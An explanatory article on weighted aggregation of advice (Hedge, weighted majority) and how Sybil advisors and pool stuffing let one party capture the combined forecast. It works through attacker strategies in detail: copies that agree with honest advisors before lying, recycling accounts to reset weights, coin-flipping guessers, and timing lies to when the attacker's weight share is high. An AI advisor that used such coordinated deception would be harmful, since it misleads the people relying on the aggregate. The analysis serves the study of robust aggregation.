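# Pool stuffing and Sybil advisors in weighted aggregation of AI advice

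## What does a weighted pool of advisors guarantee?

Prediction with expert advice is the branch of learning theory about combining forecasts from several sources when nobody knows beforehand which to trust. The rule that combines them is called an aggregator. A standard aggregator gives every advisor some initial weight, averages their advice by weight, and, once the outcome is known, cuts the weight of those that erred. Theorists have proved strong guarantees for such rules, and these guarantees weaken only slowly as the pool grows. That is a reason to admit anyone who applies, but open admission lets one party enter many advisors under separate names. Advisors that look separate but are controlled by one party are called Sybil advisors, and adding many advisors to a pool to gain weight in the aggregate is called pool stuffing.

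Suppose an importer asks a pool of AI advisors every working morning how likely that day's shipment is to clear customs before the warehouse closes. Each advisor returns a probability. The importer combines the answers into one figure, uses it to decide how many trucks to book and how much storage to rent, and learns by evening whether the shipment cleared. A thousand rounds take about four years. The advisors come from outside vendors, and the importer has inspected none of them. Some may be excellent, some useless, and some may belong to a storage company that earns more whenever the importer expects a delay.

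The learning literature calls the advisors "experts", whether or not they know anything. Loss is the score of one answer against the outcome. For the importer it can be the gap between the stated probability and the truth, with 1 for a shipment that cleared and 0 for one that did not, so that an advisor that answered 0.9 loses 0.1 if the shipment clears and 0.9 if it doesn't. Regret is the importer's total loss minus the total loss of the best single advisor in hindsight. (One can also compute the regret to any particular advisor, by subtracting that advisor's total instead.)

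Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the field's main textbook, drop the usual statistical assumption that outcomes come from a random process. The bounds hold whether the customs office behaves randomly, follows a fixed schedule, or reacts maliciously to the importer's forecasts. Regret suits this setting because it compares the importer's performance with the advisors' on the same shipments, which requires no model of the customs office.

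### Why the price of a larger pool is a logarithm

A simpler version of the problem shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the advisors answer only yes or no, and one of them never errs, but nobody knows which. The importer can follow the majority of the advisors that have not yet erred. Each time the importer is wrong, at least half of those advisors were wrong too and are dropped. The importer therefore makes at most three mistakes with ten advisors, and at most nineteen with a million.

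This rule, the Halving Algorithm, fails when no advisor is perfect, because it eventually removes every advisor. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, fixed this by cutting an advisor's weight by a fixed factor after each mistake instead of removing the advisor. A less clean version of the same counting argument shows that, if the factor is one half, the number of mistakes is at most about 2.4 times the sum of the best advisor's mistakes and the base-2 logarithm of the pool size.

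Because of the factor of 2.4, an importer whose best advisor makes 100 errors in 1,000 rounds could make 248, even with only ten advisors in the pool. Much of that gap comes from forcing a yes-or-no answer from a divided pool. Littlestone and Warmuth also studied a version that picks its answer at random in proportion to the weights, and showed that its long-run error rate can come arbitrarily close to the best advisor's.

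### Hedge and its bound

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method to any loss between 0 and 1 and named the result Hedge. They illustrate it with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to split his stake among his friends according to how well each is doing.

Hedge has two ingredients. Each advisor $i$ has an entry weight $w_i$, the weight it holds before it has any record, and the entry weights add up to 1. The learning rate $\eta$ is a positive number that sets how sharply Hedge cuts weight after a loss. If $L_{i,t}$ is the total loss of advisor $i$ over the first $t$ rounds, its weight after those rounds is

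$$w_{i,t} = w_i \, e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}.$$

The importer's forecast for the next round is the average of the advisors' forecasts, weighted by their current weights. Freund and Schapire write the weight update with $\beta = e^{-\eta}$, multiplying an advisor's weight by $\beta^{\ell}$ after a round with loss $\ell$, but the rule is the same. At $\eta = 0.136$, an advisor that is completely wrong one morning keeps 87 per cent of its weight. Its weight falls to a tenth of that of a rival that started with the same weight only after it has lost about 17 points more than the rival.

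The proof that this works tracks the total weight $W_t$ of the pool after $t$ rounds. This weight starts at 1 and never increases.

It cannot fall too far, because the total is at least as large as the weight of any one member. After $T$ rounds, for every advisor $i$,

$$W_T \ge w_i \, e^{-\eta L_{i,T}}.$$

On the other hand it must fall whenever the importer does badly. In each round the total shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of $e^{-\eta \ell}$ over the pool, where $\ell$ is an advisor's loss in that round. A classical inequality due to Hoeffding puts this factor at no more than $e^{-\eta \bar\ell + \eta^2/8}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the weighted average of the losses. The importer's own loss is never larger than $\bar\ell$, since for a convex loss such as the gap above, averaging the forecasts does at least as well as averaging the scores. Multiplying over all rounds, and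 writing $\hat L_T$ for the importer's total loss, gives

$$W_T \le e^{-\eta \hat L_T + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Put the two inequalities together, take logarithms and divide by $\eta$:

$$\hat L_T - L_{i,T} \le \frac{\ln(1/w_i)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left side is the regret to advisor $i$. On the right, the first term is the cost of lifting a good advisor up from its entry weight, and a higher learning rate makes it smaller. The second term is the cost of jumping at noise, and a higher learning rate makes it larger. With $N$ advisors and equal entry weights, $\ln(1/w_i)$ is $\ln N$ for everyone. The best compromise is then $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and the regret to the best advisor is at most

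$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the equal-weight case and leave unequal entry weights as an exercise. Freund and Schapire treat the entry weights as a "prior", used to record which advisors one expects to do well.

### What a million advisors cost

For the importer's 1,000 rounds the formula gives the following.

| Advisors in the pool | Tuned learning rate | Bound on regret | Bound per round |
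|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.136 | 34 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.235 | 59 | 0.059 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.332 | 83 | 0.083 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.407 | 102 | 0.102 |

Growing the pool from ten advisors to a million raises the bound from about 34 to about 83, and doubling it to two million adds only about 2 more. The bound is lower when the pool contains a very good advisor. If the importer knows roughly how small the best advisor's total loss $L^*$ will be and tunes the learning rate to it, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a regret bound of $\sqrt{2 L^* \ln N} + \ln N$. As $L^*$ approaches zero, this bound falls to about 2 points for ten advisors and about 14 for a million.

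A larger pool is attractive to a designer because it can improve the guarantee on total loss, which is what the importer cares about. That guarantee is the best advisor's loss plus the regret bound. Enlarging the pool raises the regret bound by 49 points over four years, but it can also bring in a better advisor. If even one newcomer in the million beats the best of the original ten by more than 49 points, about 0.05 per shipment, the guarantee improves. The importer doesn't need to know which newcomer it is, or interview or test anyone, and a bad advisor seems to do no harm beyond slightly increasing the logarithm in the regret bound.

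The founding papers encourage this reading. Freund and Schapire call their bound "reasonable even for a very large number of strategies". The drawback Littlestone and Warmuth see in a large pool is computation: the master algorithm has to run every member, so efficiency favors a smaller pool than keeping mistakes low does. That concern was sensible for the kind of pool they had in mind, a "pool of known algorithms" that the designer assembles. In one example, the pool is about $\log_2 n$ copies of a single learning algorithm, each tuned to a different guess at an unknown parameter. Like Sybil advisors, these copies have one owner, but that owner is the designer, who has no reason to cheat.

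No aggregator can avoid the logarithm in general. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that for the absolute loss (the importer's loss) no rule can beat $\sqrt{(T/2) \ln N}$ in the limit of many rounds and many advisors, a result they credit to Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, in *How to Use Expert Advice*. The argument supposes that the outcomes are fair coin tosses and that every advisor guesses at random. Any aggregator then loses half a point per round on average, or 500 over the thousand rounds. But for long runs and large pools, the luckiest advisor beats 500 by close to $\sqrt{(T/2) \ln N}$, which is 83 for the importer's pool of a million. Regret compares the importer with the best record, which in a large enough pool may be due to luck, so the importer can have regret that no forecasting method could have avoided.

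### The conditions on the bound

The theorem holds under conditions that are harmless in a textbook and less so in a business.

Losses must lie between 0 and 1, on the same scale in every round. If losses can be as large as $M > 1$, Hedge can be run on the losses divided by $M$, but the bound on the original losses is then $M$ times as large. Suppose 999 of the importer's shipments matter equally and one, a cargo of vaccines, matters a hundred times as much. Then $M$ is 100 and the bound for a million advisors is about 8,300. The importer can lose at most 1,099, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the importer instead keeps scoring every shipment from 0 to 1, the bound of 83 still holds, but the vaccines count no more than any other shipment.

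The theorem also requires the importer to learn the outcome of every round and score every advisor on it before the next one. It does not cover shipments whose outcome the importer never learns, or learns only if the importer acts on the forecast. The textbook treats limited feedback as a separate problem with its own bounds.

The advice must also be something the importer can average, such as probabilities. If the advice is a choice among three ports, the importer would instead pick one advisor at random, in proportion to weight, and follow it. The bound then applies to expected loss. The pick has to be random because an adversary who sets the outcomes can make the importer wrong every time if the same weights always produce the same yes-or-no answer.

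The best learning rate depends on both the number of rounds and the number of advisors, so the importer has to know both at the start. Not knowing the number of rounds is a mild problem. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi let the learning rate decline over time, which roughly doubles the bound, from 83 to about 168 for a million advisors over 1,000 rounds. Tuning for the wrong pool size also weakens the bound. An importer that tunes for ten advisors but admits a million on the first day, without retuning, has a bound of about 119 instead of 83. Retuning means raising the learning rate from 0.136 to 0.332, which lets whoever fills the pool influence how sharply Hedge reacts. The basic theorem does not cover advisors that join partway through, since it assumes a fixed pool that is present from the first round.

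### What the bound leaves open

The proof holds for any advice, whoever supplies it, including advice from a million accounts that the storage company coordinates minute by minute with full knowledge of the weights. Pool stuffing therefore cannot break the theorem, and it is wrong to claim that Sybil advisors "defeat" Hedge in that sense. If a million advisors are in the pool from the start and the learning rate is tuned to that number, the importer's regret after 1,000 rounds is at most 83. But the bound doesn't establish whether the importer can tolerate that much regret, or what else can go wrong while regret stays within it.

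The total does not show when the losses occur. At the learning rate tuned for a million advisors, the bound on regret after $n$ rounds is about $41.6 + 0.042n$. Regret after $n$ rounds can never exceed $n$, so the bound rules nothing out until round 44. For the first two months of mornings, the theorem is consistent with forecasts that are completely wrong every day while some honest advisor is completely right. This matters to an importer whose vaccines arrive in the third week. With ten advisors and the rate tuned for ten, that period lasts 17 rounds.

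The bound is also relative to the best advisor, who may be poor. An importer that ignores all advice and answers one half every morning loses exactly 500 over the thousand rounds. If the best of a million advisors loses 450, the bound guarantees only that the importer loses at most 533, which is a weaker guarantee than it gets by ignoring them all. The importer can add a dummy advisor that always answers one half, but the same regret allowance of 83 applies to the dummy, so this only caps the total loss at 583.

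The literature does consider advisors that are copies of one another rather than independent. In *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, Chernov and Vovk (2010) consider a pool where each advisor has several names, so that much of the advice is identical. They argue that a good bound should depend on the real number of advisors rather than the nominal number, $N$. Their bound, like an earlier one for the NormalHedge algorithm, replaces $N$ with $1/\epsilon$, which they call the effective number of advisors. Here $\epsilon$ is the fraction of the pool that does at least as well as the standard of comparison. In *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tighten bounds of this kind for sequences on which a certain weighted variance of the regrets stays small, and also measure the pool by $\epsilon$.

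If every advisor in the importer's pool appears under ten names, the fraction of good ones doesn't change, so the larger pool doesn't weaken the guarantee. This depends on every advisor being copied equally. Suppose instead that a pool has ten advisors, one of them good, and the storage company adds 999,990 copies of its own bad advisor. The pool still contains ten distinct opinions, but the good advisor is now one in a million, so the effective number by this definition is a million, the same as if all the added advisors had been different. The logarithmic term in the guarantee therefore grows as the good advisors' share of the entry weight shrinks. These bounds reduce that term when the copies are good, but not when they are bad.

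The term "Sybil attack" comes from computer security. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks (networks of computers with no central server), distinguishes an entity, the actual party or machine, from an identity, the name under which it appears. A computer with no direct knowledge of the others sees only identities. Many such networks guard against faulty machines by giving the same task to several of them, which works only if the identities belong to different entities. Douceur defines a Sybil attack as the forging of multiple identities, which leads the victim to count one party as many.

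He then proves that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under assumptions about equal resources and close coordination that he considers unrealistic for large systems. Two of his lemmas apply to the importer with little change. A party with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass for $\rho$ separate participants, however demanding the admission test. And if the system tests newcomers one at a time instead of all at once, as an importer does when it admits vendors as they apply, a single party can enter as many identities as it likes by reusing the same resources for each test. Douceur's paper does not consider entrants that are themselves software, which may need only another account to gain another identity.

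With equal entry weights, Hedge starts by counting identities, like the networks Douceur had in mind, because no advisor has a record yet. A storage company that controls 999,990 of a million advisors therefore supplies 99.999 per cent of the importer's first forecast. Hedge looks safer than those networks once it can weigh advisors by their records, because even a thousand identities with bad records soon have little influence.

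## How do copies take over the average before they lose any weight?

How soon a bad record costs an advisor its influence depends on how much weight it started with and on the learning rate, and it can take months. Suppose the importer's pool has 1,000 advisors with equal entry weights. Ten are honest, and on the first morning they put the chance that the shipment clears at 0.2. A haulage company, which charges for every truck the importer books whether or not there is anything to load, controls the other 990. They are copies, and all of them answer 0.9. The importer's forecast is then

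$$0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.893.$$

The importer books the trucks, but the shipment stays in customs. Without the ten honest advisors, the forecast would have been 0.9, so their advice moved it by only 0.007.

### The copies' share of the weight

That evening Hedge cuts the copies' weights more than the honest advisors'. The arithmetic is simplest if the copies are completely wrong every morning and the honest advisors completely right. After $k$ such rounds each copy has $e^{-\eta k}$ times its entry weight, while the honest advisors still have all of theirs. The copies' share of the total is

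$$s_k = \frac{990\,e^{-\eta k}}{990\,e^{-\eta k} + 10} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\eta k}/99}.$$

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) derives the general formula for a pool of one honest and one malicious advisor. If the malicious advisor starts with a share $\rho$ of the weight and each error multiplies its weight by $\epsilon$, its share after $k$ errors is $1/(1 + (1/\rho - 1)\,\epsilon^{-k})$. The formula also covers the haulage company, with $\rho = 0.99$, because 990 identical answers affect the average exactly as one answer with 990 times the weight would.

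The copies hold more than half of the weight while $e^{\eta k}$ is below 99, or for about $\ln(99)/\eta$ rounds. The table gives their share at three learning rates, the last of which is tuned for 1,000 advisors and 10,000 rounds.

| Copies' errors so far | Each error halves the weight (η = 0.693) | η = 0.1 | η = 0.074 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 76% | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 97% | 98% |
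| 20 | under 0.01% | 93% | 96% |
| 50 | practically none | 40% | 71% |
| 100 | practically none | 0.4% | 6% |
| Rounds with a majority | 7 | 46 | 62 |

At the slowest of these rates, the copies lose about one percentage point of influence after being completely wrong ten mornings in a row. Their weight falls by 7 per cent each morning, but they have so much of it that the average barely changes until the honest advisors' share is no longer tiny.

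Sixty-two working mornings are about three months, and the takeover is likely to last longer. Advisors seldom answer exactly 0 or 1. If the copies answer 0.9 and the honest advisors 0.2, a shipment that fails to clear adds 0.9 to each copy's loss and 0.2 to each honest advisor's. The gap then grows by 0.7 a morning, and the copies keep their majority for 89 mornings. Honest advisors also make mistakes. Etesami and colleagues point out that, with yes-or-no answers, the malicious share changes only in rounds where the two sides disagree. If the honest advisors give such answers and are wrong one morning in five, while the copies are always wrong, the takeover lasts about 77 mornings.

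It follows that the copies don't have to strike in the first week. While they give the same answers as the honest advisors they keep 99 per cent of the weight, for a year if they like, and their 62 mornings begin when they first disagree. (Working out how to spread lies over a long run so as to do the most damage is a separate and harder problem.)

Adding copies lengthens the haulage company's takeover only slowly. Each doubling of their number adds $\ln(2)/\eta$ rounds, or about nine mornings at the tuned rate. If the company enters 999,990 copies instead of 990, and the importer doesn't retune, the takeover grows from 62 mornings to 155. The same logarithm that makes a large pool seem to do little harm to the designer also gives the attacker diminishing returns, with most of the effect coming from the first few hundred accounts.

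### Why not just learn faster?

Halving an advisor's weight after each error would end the takeover in seven rounds. But honest advisors also make errors, and halving their weight each time would keep swinging the average toward whichever advisor has been lucky lately. For 1,000 advisors and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound on regret is 186 at the tuned rate and 876 at the halving rate.

The best rate for long-run regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so the takeover lengthens in proportion to that square root. An importer that plans for 1,000 rounds uses a rate of 0.235 and loses 20 mornings to the copies. Planning for 10,000 rounds lowers the regret bound per round from 0.059 to 0.019 but lengthens the takeover to 62 mornings. Chernov and Vovk prove one of their simpler bounds at half the best tuned rate, which over 10,000 rounds doubles the total bound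 to 372 and the takeover to 124 mornings.

A declining rate quickly reduces the weight of copies that lie from the start, but copies can get around it by waiting. The textbook version starts with a very high rate, lowers it each round, and applies the current rate to each advisor's whole record. With 1,000 advisors, copies that are completely wrong on the first morning drop from 99 per cent of the weight to about 34 per cent by the second. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, also find, for a pool of two, that fixed multiplicative weights cannot resist a malicious advisor and that an adaptive version resists better. However, if the copies agree with the honest advisors for 1,000 mornings before they start lying, the rate has fallen to 0.235 and they still hold most of the weight for 20 mornings. If they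 wait for most of the 10,000 mornings, they hold it for close to 62.

### Averaging, voting and picking one advisor

For yes-or-no advice, the importer could instead use the same weights to take a weighted majority vote or to pick one advisor at random, with probability proportional to weight. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, compares the two methods.

Under a weighted vote, the 990 copies decide the answer for the first 62 mornings, and the honest advisors decide it after that. The honest advisors start with one per cent of the weight, which is too little to change the vote. Averaging and random selection change gradually. On the fortieth morning the copies have 84 per cent of the weight, so the average is off by 0.84 and a random pick follows a copy with probability 0.84. By the eightieth morning the vote is right every time, but the average is still off by 0.22 and the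 random pick is wrong about one time in five.

Over the whole run, the three methods have almost equal totals: the vote makes 62 errors, the average loses 62.4 points, and random selection makes 62.4 errors in expectation. The last two match because, as *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* explains, one can read a weighted average of yes-or-no answers as the probability of answering yes, and its absolute loss as the probability of an error. So the choice of method affects when the importer is wrong, and how badly on a given day, but barely changes the total loss the copies cause. An importer that only needs to be roughly right may prefer the average, but for a single cargo of vaccines in the first month, none of the three is better than the others.

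Rules that throw out extreme answers, such as taking the median, don't help against a majority of copies, because the honest answers are then the extreme ones. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments in a different setting, where hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Three defenses against bad contributions failed once half of the participants were fake.

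### How regret stays low

Those 62 points of regret are well within Hedge's guarantee, which allows 186 over 10,000 rounds, and they average 0.006 a round. But about 53 of them fall in the first 62 mornings, when the importer does little more than repeat the haulage company's answer.

The Hedge guarantee already allows for this loss, so a captured start is not a malfunction. The first term of the bound, $\ln(1/w_i)/\eta$, accounts for the loss incurred while good advice rises from its entry weight. The ten honest advisors all give the same advice, so they can be treated as a single advisor with an entry weight of 0.01, which makes the term $\ln(100)/0.0743$, or 62. This loss becomes negligible per round only when averaged over a very long run. An importer that wipes all records every January, perhaps because customs rules change with the year, incurs it again each time.

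### Guessers with every possible record

Identical answers are easy to notice, and an importer might decide to count them once. The haulage company can avoid that by having its accounts disagree. Ten rounds of yes-or-no questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of answers, so with 1,024 accounts the company can give each account a different sequence. Whatever happens at customs, one account will have a perfect record after ten rounds and ten more will have made a single mistake, even though none of them has any information about the outcomes.

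The same pool gives a small, exact version of the coin-toss argument for the $\ln N$ term. Any forecast of ten fair tosses loses 5 points on average. The best account loses nothing, so the importer's expected regret is 5, which is half of $\log_2 1{,}024$. With 2,048 accounts the company can cover eleven rounds, which raises the expected regret to 5.5. Each doubling of the pool adds half a point of expected regret, however the importer forecasts.

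*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states that the Halving Algorithm makes at most $\log_2 K$ mistakes with $K$ advisors if one of them is perfect. The pool of guessers also makes this guarantee useless. The pool always contains a perfect advisor because it covers every sequence, but $\log_2 1{,}024$ is ten, so the algorithm could be wrong in all ten rounds and still meet the guarantee.

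Over longer runs nobody can cover every sequence, but luck does much of the same work. Among a million accounts that toss a coin each morning, the best will typically be right about 74 times in the first 100. Around 39 will be right at least 70 times, which is the record one would expect from a real advisor with 70 per cent accuracy. (The limit formula for the luckiest guesser gives 76 here.)

Something like this happens to real AI models on leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. As a test, the researchers entered the same model twice. One entry scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so chance alone could explain the gap, and a developer allowed to withdraw the lower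 score would have gained four places without improving the model. The researchers also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Such variants differ in quality, so not all of the gain from testing many is luck. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the same ranking, but the result of the duplicate test doesn't depend on whether they are fair to rivals.

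Luck can decide a large contest even when nobody cheats. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) considers tournaments in which contestants give probabilities for about 100 events, under a scoring rule that favors the more accurate of any two contestants. In simulations of a large field that includes some very accurate forecasters, the winner is probably not one of the most accurate.

Lucky guessers mislead Hedge less than they mislead a leaderboard, because Hedge never follows the top record alone. After ten rounds at $\eta = 0.1$, the perfect account among the 1,024 guessers has only 0.16 per cent of the guessers' combined weight. At the halving rate it has 1.7 per cent, so learning faster also means promoting lucky accounts faster. Hedge is still vulnerable to the guessers' combined weight. Of the accounts with any given record, half say yes in the next round and half say no, so their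 combined answer is exactly one half every round. This favours neither yes nor no, but it drowns out the other advisors.

Copies that guess at random can keep most of the weight for a long time. Suppose a pool has ten honest advisors, each right on 70 mornings in every 100, and 999,990 coin-flippers, with the learning rate tuned for a million advisors and 1,000 rounds. The honest advisors' share of the weight rises from 0.001 per cent to 0.2 per cent after 100 mornings and reaches half after roughly 220. Copies that were wrong every day would lose their majority after about 50. The guessers last longer because each is wrong only half of the time, and because the luckier ones lose weight more slowly. Meanwhile, the importer forecasts about as well as it would with no advice. On any morning while its accounts still hold nearly all of the weight, the haulage company can tell them to stop tossing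 coins and say 0.9.

Numerai, a hedge fund that trades on a combination of predictions from outside data scientists, attracted many guessers early on. In *Staking, Signals, and Other Techniques for Intelligence Coordination*, the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by the fund's founder, Richard Craib, he recalls thousands of accounts that submitted random signals in the hope of getting lucky. In *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?*, a thread on the company's forum, an early participant recalls that people heavily abused the rule of one account per person, and that a lot of time went into finding and removing connected groups of accounts. Both accounts are recollections, and neither gives a figure for the damage. *Numeraire* (Craib, Bradway and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the fund's system of deposits, gives overfitting (models that fit past data and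 fail on new data) as the reason for it and doesn't mention fake accounts. The guessers seem to have been after prize money rather than influence over trades, and one lucky account in a thousand is enough for that if the unlucky ones cost nothing.

### Newcomers and returning names

So far every advisor has been in the pool from the first morning. In practice vendors apply all year, and the importer must decide how much weight to give each new advisor. The obvious choice is the weight the other advisors started with.

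Starting newcomers at weight 1 favors them heavily, because in the standard form of Hedge weights only go down. An honest advisor that loses a tenth of a point each morning has lost 20 points after 200 mornings. At $\eta = 0.1$, its weight has fallen from 1 to $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. A newcomer then has 7.4 times its weight, despite having no track record. If the pool consists of 100 such incumbents, 14 new accounts are enough for a majority. A faster learning rate increases the newcomer's advantage. If each lost point halves the weight, a setting that gets rid of the original copies in a week, a newcomer has about a million times the weight of the same incumbent.

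Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, faced this problem in a pool with no attackers. Their system adapts to changing conditions by adding a newly trained model each time the combined prediction is wrong. To keep new models from dominating, it first rescales the existing weights so that the best incumbent has weight 1, then adds the new model at the same weight. This works when the designer adds models one at a time. But when applicants can open as many accounts as they like, 990 newcomers still outweigh ten excellent incumbents by 99 to 1, because each newcomer has as much weight as the best incumbent.

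Kolter and Maloof's earlier method, AddExp, gives a new model a fixed fraction of the pool's total weight. With a fraction of one tenth, eight accounts that enter one after another hold 53 per cent of the weight, whether the pool started with ten members or a million. A more careful rule for latecomers, in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009), leaves an inactive advisor's weight unchanged and raises an active advisor's weight whenever it does better than the combined forecast, so good incumbents gain on absent advisors.

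Easy entry also makes it pointless to punish anyone. Suppose the haulage company closes its 990 accounts every evening and opens 990 new ones, so that every copy starts the morning with a clean record and a weight of 1. The company's share of the total weight never falls below 99 per cent, and it rises slowly as the honest advisors lose weight through ordinary errors. The takeover that lasted 62 mornings now never ends, and the importer's regret grows by nearly a full point a day. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed pool, but it means that the importer's weights carry no information about the haulage company, the party the importer most needs to learn about.

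*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the same weakness in online communities. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing, but if only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If names are permanent, everyone can do well by cooperating with newcomers and anyone who behaved last time, and punishing the rest. This fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, collect 2, and come back as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. Giving newcomers the full entry weight in Hedge is the same kind of trust. eBay tried to limit the problem by carrying a user's feedback over to a new name, but Friedman and Resnick note that a user could register again from a different email address.

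They then prove that, in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional honest mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which established members treat newcomers badly until the newcomers have built a record of good behavior. The result assumes that people want to keep trading with each other, which may not be true of whoever owns the importer's accounts. Newcomers are still at a disadvantage here, because a good vendor that applies in the importer's third year starts with no evidence that the haulage company's newest account couldn't also show.

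## How much harm can an attacker do over time?

So far, the haulage company has simply given wrong answers every morning until its weight is gone. A cleverer attacker could mix lies with correct answers, regaining weight between lies. Theorists have worked out how much this helps the attacker, mostly for pools of two advisors.

### Lying every time

In the model that Etesami and colleagues analyze, an honest advisor and a malicious one each answer yes or no. The honest advisor is right with probability $\mu$ in each round, independently of earlier rounds. The attacker knows $\mu$, the aggregator's rule and, before it answers, the true outcome. As before, the aggregator cuts an advisor's weight by a fixed factor each time that advisor is wrong. The attacker tries to maximize the aggregator's total absolute loss over $N$ rounds.

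Suppose the attacker simply lies in every round. When the honest advisor is wrong too, the forecast is completely wrong, and both weights fall by the same factor, so the attacker's share doesn't change. When the honest advisor is right, the aggregator loses an amount equal to the attacker's share, and that share then falls. If $s_j$ is the attacker's share after $j$ such falls, which follows from its starting share $\rho$ by the formula given earlier, the expected total loss is

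$$(1-\mu)N + \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} P(Z > j)\, s_j,$$

where $Z$ is the number of rounds in which the honest advisor is right.

The first term is what the honest advisor would have lost on its own. The second is the harm the attacker adds, and over a long run it approaches the sum of all the $s_j$, which is a constant. With equal starting weights and a factor of one half, that sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9 + ..., or about 1.26. If the honest advisor is right four mornings in five, an attacker that lies on all 1,000 of the importer's mornings raises the total loss from 200 to about 201.

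Etesami and colleagues prove that if an attacker must fix its whole sequence of answers in advance, the best sequence causes only $1 + O(\sqrt{\ln N / N})$ times the loss of constant lying, so its relative advantage vanishes as the run gets longer. They conclude that multiplicative weights is not very robust, because an attacker that simply lies every round does nearly as much damage as one that plans the best sequence. The theorem can also be read as more reassuring, because most of the loss in both cases comes from the honest advisor's own errors, and the proof shows that no fixed sequence adds more than on the order of $\sqrt{N \ln N}$ to the loss from those errors.

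For runs of moderate length, Etesami and colleagues describe a plan that beats constant lying. Against an honest advisor that is right four times in five, the attacker lies once, tells the truth four times, repeats this for the first half of the run, and then lies to the end. On average, the four truthful rounds restore the weight lost through the one lie, because the lie lowers the attacker's share with probability 0.8 and each truthful round raises it with probability 0.2. For runs of 10 to 26 rounds, they also computed the true optimum, and this kind of plan came very close to it.

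### What copies add

This formula for total loss holds for any starting share, so it also covers pool stuffing. Suppose ten honest advisors always give the right answer and the copies always give the wrong one. The table shows the total harm over a long run at two learning rates, one that halves an advisor's weight after each error and a slower one tuned for 1,000 advisors and 10,000 rounds.

| Copies | Their starting share | Total harm, weights halved | Total harm, η = 0.074 |
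|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.26 | 9.6 |
| 990 | 99% | 7.14 | 62 |
| 999,990 | 99.999% | 17.1 | 155 |

Going from ten copies to 990 multiplies their number by 99 and the harm by less than seven. The sum is very nearly

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho} + \frac{\rho}{2},$$

where $1-\rho$ is the honest advisors' share at the start. The logarithm appears because a wrong morning costs the importer almost a full point while the copies hold nearly all the weight, and almost nothing once they hold little. The total is therefore roughly the number of errors it takes to bring the copies' combined weight down to the honest advisors' level. If each error halves that weight, twice as many copies need only one more halving, which costs the importer one more point.

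This ceiling assumes that the company must keep its accounts and the records they acquire. If it can replace them with new accounts, the sum starts again from its first term.

### Lying only when it pays

An attacker that watches the weights as it goes can do better than one that commits in advance. If its current share is $\rho$, a lie costs the importer $1-\mu+\mu\rho$ on average in that round, and a truthful answer costs $(1-\mu)(1-\rho)$. The lie always does more damage at once. But it may lower the attacker's share, whereas a truthful answer raises the share if the honest advisor happens to be wrong. Write $\rho^-$ and $\rho^+$ for the share one step down and one step up, and $V_n(\rho)$ for the most damage the attacker can do with $n$ rounds left. Then $V_{n+1}(\rho)$ is the larger of

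$$1-\mu+\mu\rho + \mu V_n(\rho^-) + (1-\mu)V_n(\rho)$$

for lying and

$$(1-\mu)(1-\rho) + (1-\mu)V_n(\rho^+) + \mu V_n(\rho)$$

for telling the truth.

A dynamic programme solves this by starting at the last round, where lying is always best, and working backwards. The number of possible histories at least doubles with every round, but a step up cancels a step down, so after $k$ rounds the attacker's share can take only about $2k$ different values. Etesami and colleagues show that the computation takes on the order of $N^3$ steps for $N$ rounds. For 1,000 rounds that is about a billion steps, which a laptop can handle.

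They don't find a simple description of the optimal policy. Bayraktar and colleagues get a lower bound on its value from a strategy one could carry out by hand. The attacker lies until a lie costs it weight. It then tells the truth until the honest advisor errs, which restores the weight, and goes back to lying. The importer's average loss per round is

$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)(\rho-\rho^-).$$

If the advisors start with equal weights, each wrong answer halves an advisor's weight, and the honest advisor is right 80 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.227 a morning instead of 0.2. Over 1,000 mornings the attacker adds about 27 points of harm, compared with 1.26 from constant lying.

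This attacker lies in one round in five over the long run, so it is exactly as accurate as the honest advisor, and an importer that looked only at accuracy would rate the two equally. All the harm comes from timing, since the attacker lies when its share is high and tells the truth when its share is low.

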